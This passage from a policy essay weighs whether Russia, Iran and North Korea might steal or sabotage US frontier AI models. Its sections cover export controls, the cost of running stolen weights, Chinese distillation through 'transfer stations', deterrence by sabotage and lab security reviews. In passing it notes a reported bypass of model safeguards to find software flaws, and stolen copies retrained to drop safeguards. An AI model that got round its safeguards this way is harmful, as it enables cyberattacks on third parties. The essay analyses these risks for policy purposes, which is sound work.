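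The United States has no comparable standing control on model weights. It introduced one in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and officials were to refuse most licence applications, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally removed the control on weights. Embargoes and sanctions still restrict dealings with the three countries.

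For 18 days in June 2026 the government controlled two models much more strictly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreigners, so it turned both models off for everyone.

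The department cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

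This episode is a poor test of whether controls on AI lead to theft. Eighteen days is too short for most deep intrusions, and the order cut off America's allies along with its enemies. But the order revealed which two models American officials considered especially dangerous, which may have made foreign spies more eager to steal them.

### What a stolen model would be worth

Chip controls could make model weights more valuable to a thief, because a state needs many chips to train a model but far fewer to run one. Suppose an advanced chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Training a model with 10^26 calculations would then take

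10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

on one chip, or about 8,000 years. A state with 1,000 such chips would need eight years.

To run the finished model, the thief mainly needs enough memory to hold it. If the model has 2 trillion weights and each takes one byte, the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips would hold the weights, and about 32 would leave some memory for the model's working data. A state could plausibly smuggle in 32 chips. They could serve a few teams of hackers, but a government would need far more to offer the model to its whole population or run many thousands of agents.

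The file's size wouldn't necessarily stop a thief, who could copy 2,000 gigabytes in less than two days at 100 megabits a second. Hackers at Iran's Mabna Institute stole more than 15 times as much academic material, though over several years and from hundreds of universities. But an AI company can watch for unusually large transfers out of one protected system, which is easier than noticing many small thefts at different universities.

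Russia could probably do the most with stolen weights. Its companies Sber and Yandex train their own language models and run large data centres, so they have people who could adapt a stolen model and run it efficiently. The developer would also have no control over how Russian hackers used their copy. When Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group using Claude to spy on Ukrainian drone makers, it blocked the accounts. It couldn't have blocked a copy running in Moscow, and the thieves could have retrained that copy to ignore its safeguards.

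Iran has less computing power and would have to protect it from air strikes. A stolen model might still help its hackers understand industrial equipment, and a small installation would be easier to hide than a large data centre. North Korea probably has the least computing power. Its hackers could run a stolen model on rented or hijacked machines abroad, or use it to improve their false job applications. They might also try to sell the weights or demand a ransom for not publishing them. That would suit groups that mostly want money, but stolen cryptocurrency is much easier to spend.

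### Easier ways to get a good model

Russia, Iran and North Korea don't have to steal a model to get a capable one. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are some months behind the best American ones. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone with enough computing power can then run it, and no American company can cut off their access.

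These open models also limit how long a stolen model stays valuable. If open models catch up in six months and the thieves need four months to break in, copy the weights and get the model working, their advantage lasts only two months. A state might still want that advantage during a war, but most uses known so far, such as writing phishing emails or sorting stolen documents, hardly require the best model.

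Hackers who want the best model can often rent it under a false name. If the developer closes their account, they can switch to another company's model, as Iran's CyberAv3ngers seem to have prepared to do. Rented access is less reliable than a stolen copy because the developer can monitor and block it, but hackers who rent don't have to break in or have chips of their own to run the model.

China might also help Russia, Iran and North Korea by selling them chips or letting them use models in Chinese data centres. How much it would help is uncertain. The November rule mainly targets Chinese companies, and if it works they will have less computing power to spare. They could also lose American suppliers if they openly helped a country under sanctions.

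Open models are a poor substitute for discoveries that a developer keeps secret. In early December 2026, American officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The NSA warned on 2 December that such discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

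Any large intelligence service would want those methods, and Russia's services have a particularly clear use for them because they have spent years breaking into Western networks. They might not need the model's weights. A few research notes and a program could be enough, and those files are much smaller than a frontier model, so they are easier to take unnoticed. An announcement like the NSA's seems more likely to attract spies to an AI company than another rule about chips would, but the NSA's announcement is too recent to show whether it has.

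### How Chinese companies copied American models

China is a useful comparison because American controls on AI chips are mainly aimed at it. Six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) copied abilities from American models on a large scale, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory says that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

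The Chinese companies used distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Many researchers do this legitimately, but the American companies' terms forbid it for these purposes. The Chinese companies used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round limits on where customers could be. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and automatically switched to another route when one stopped working.

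The agencies count billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They argue that the copying was central to the companies' work and made it much faster and cheaper. Not all of the advisory's dates are reliable. It says DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. The agencies also have an interest in presenting China's progress as copied from American companies.

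This campaign didn't require breaking into an American company or taking its weights, so it isn't an example of the theft that Yoo and Lee's result would predict, although chip controls may have made copying more attractive. It also doesn't show what Russia, Iran or North Korea would do. Distillation still requires enough chips to train a model, which China has and Iran and North Korea largely lack.

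Russia, Iran and North Korea may benefit from the copying anyway. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models, so hackers in Tehran or Pyongyang could freely download some abilities that originated in an American model.

### The argument that states would sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would disable a rival's AI project if it threatened to give the rival dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

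The argument begins with AI that can do AI research. If such systems improved their successors without much human help, one country could make years of progress in a short time. It might then gain weapons or defences that made other countries' nuclear forces useless, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, because afterwards it could be too late.

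Rival states would also have the means to interfere with an AI project. Their spies could follow its progress by hacking its staff, and their hackers could quietly spoil a training run or attack a data centre's power supply or cooling. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a government which knew this would hesitate to seek dominance, so the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

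Governments would struggle to know when to attack. A nuclear test is easy to recognise, but AI companies automate their research gradually, and outsiders can't see how much of it still depends on people. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by stating what they would not tolerate and by allowing inspections, but that would require cooperation between countries that suspect each other of preparing sabotage. Developers give some public signs of their progress. Faisal notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about progress towards AI that improves itself. But a foreign government can't tell from a company's warning whether it has two months or five years left to act.

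It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. A developer can keep copies of its weights and code in several places and continue elsewhere. Supporters of the argument can reply that a delay may be enough, and that the attacker can strike again. Iran's attacks on Amazon give some support to both sides, since the damage lasted for months but many customers moved to other regions. Moving a large training run would be harder than moving a bank's app, because few places have enough advanced chips.

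Attacking an AI developer would also risk war, since the United States might respond to an attack on a data centre in Texas as it would to one on a power station. To lower that risk, a state could start with covert hacking, which it can deny, and turn to missiles only if hacking failed. However, an attack large enough to stop an AI project would be difficult to hide, and one small enough to pass for an accident would probably not delay the project for long. A government would have to be very frightened of the AI to risk war with the United States.

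Hendrycks and his co-authors explain well why a state might want to stop a rival's AI project. Their argument that it would try is less convincing, since governments have often let a rival acquire a frightening weapon instead of attacking first. No publicly known attack has aimed to stop a frontier developer from training a model.

### Whether Russia, Iran or North Korea would do it

The argument fits best when the attacker has its own AI project and could catch up while its rival is delayed, as China could. If Russia, Iran or North Korea delayed OpenAI by six months, they would still be far behind, and China might benefit most. They might welcome that, but they could also avoid the risk by leaving the sabotage to China.

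Russia has the strongest motive of the three. Its status depends heavily on its nuclear weapons, so an AI that could find its submarines or disrupt its command system would be a serious threat. It also has hackers who can carry out destructive attacks on Western companies, as the attack on Viasat showed. But Russia mostly kept its destructive attacks within Ukraine, even while Western countries were arming its enemy, so it would probably not attack an American AI company over a danger it could only guess at.

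Iran has attacked data centres, but the reasons it gave, even for threatening OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi, had to do with the war and not with what AI companies might build. The Amazon sites it hit mainly served customers in the region, and destroying them wouldn't have stopped anyone in the United States from training a model. The strikes show that a state already at war with the United States may consider data centres fair targets. Such a state has less to lose by attacking a training site, if it can reach one.

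The argument applies least to North Korea. It has nuclear weapons and could fear an AI that made them useless, but its hackers mostly work to raise money, and sabotage wouldn't raise any. If Kim Jong-un had made stopping American AI a priority, his hackers would presumably have tried to exploit the opening they got at OpenAI through the Axios compromise.

Fear of a rival's lead could still increase spying without leading to sabotage. All three governments would want to know how close American companies were to a breakthrough, and spying is much less likely than sabotage to start a war. An AI company's email would be a natural target, as Microsoft's was for Russia's SVR.

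### Security at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Security reviews found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out a capable state, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. The reviews used a five-level scale of protection for model weights from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, Faisal reports. A company at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and other attackers without state support. Level 4 is meant to stop the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority ones.

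Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see many of the defences that matter. But in a risk report from August, Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

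The reviews measure how well the companies could resist an attack and don't show that one has happened. The warnings are mainly about China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that their protection was well below what they would need against "a highly capable nation-state actor like China". The most skilled Russian hackers would presumably pose a similar problem. The threat from Iran and North Korea is harder to rank, since North Korean hackers reached OpenAI through a mistake in its settings and not by defeating its best defences.

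Mehta reports that Rosen said better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see. These measures could slow their research, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

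The companies have paid more visible attention to spies among their own staff and visitors. According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices into areas with different access rules, while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks inside the company. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

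Some of these measures predate the 2026 war with Iran and that June's export order, so neither can explain them. OpenAI hired a former FBI official as its head of corporate security in August 2025, and Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year. The companies were growing fast and had more to protect, which would have been reason enough for such measures.

Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. North Korea's IT workers use a similar method, but the statement doesn't name North Korea, and other spies and ordinary fraudsters also lie about who they are. The statement is better evidence of attempts to get into an AI company than the security reviews, because Anthropic says the attempts have already happened. It doesn't establish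 whether the applicants were after the model weights or only wanted a salary.

Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir. Neither is good evidence that Russia is trying to steal AI models, because finding a bug doesn't show who planted it, and a suspect can be Russian without working for a government.
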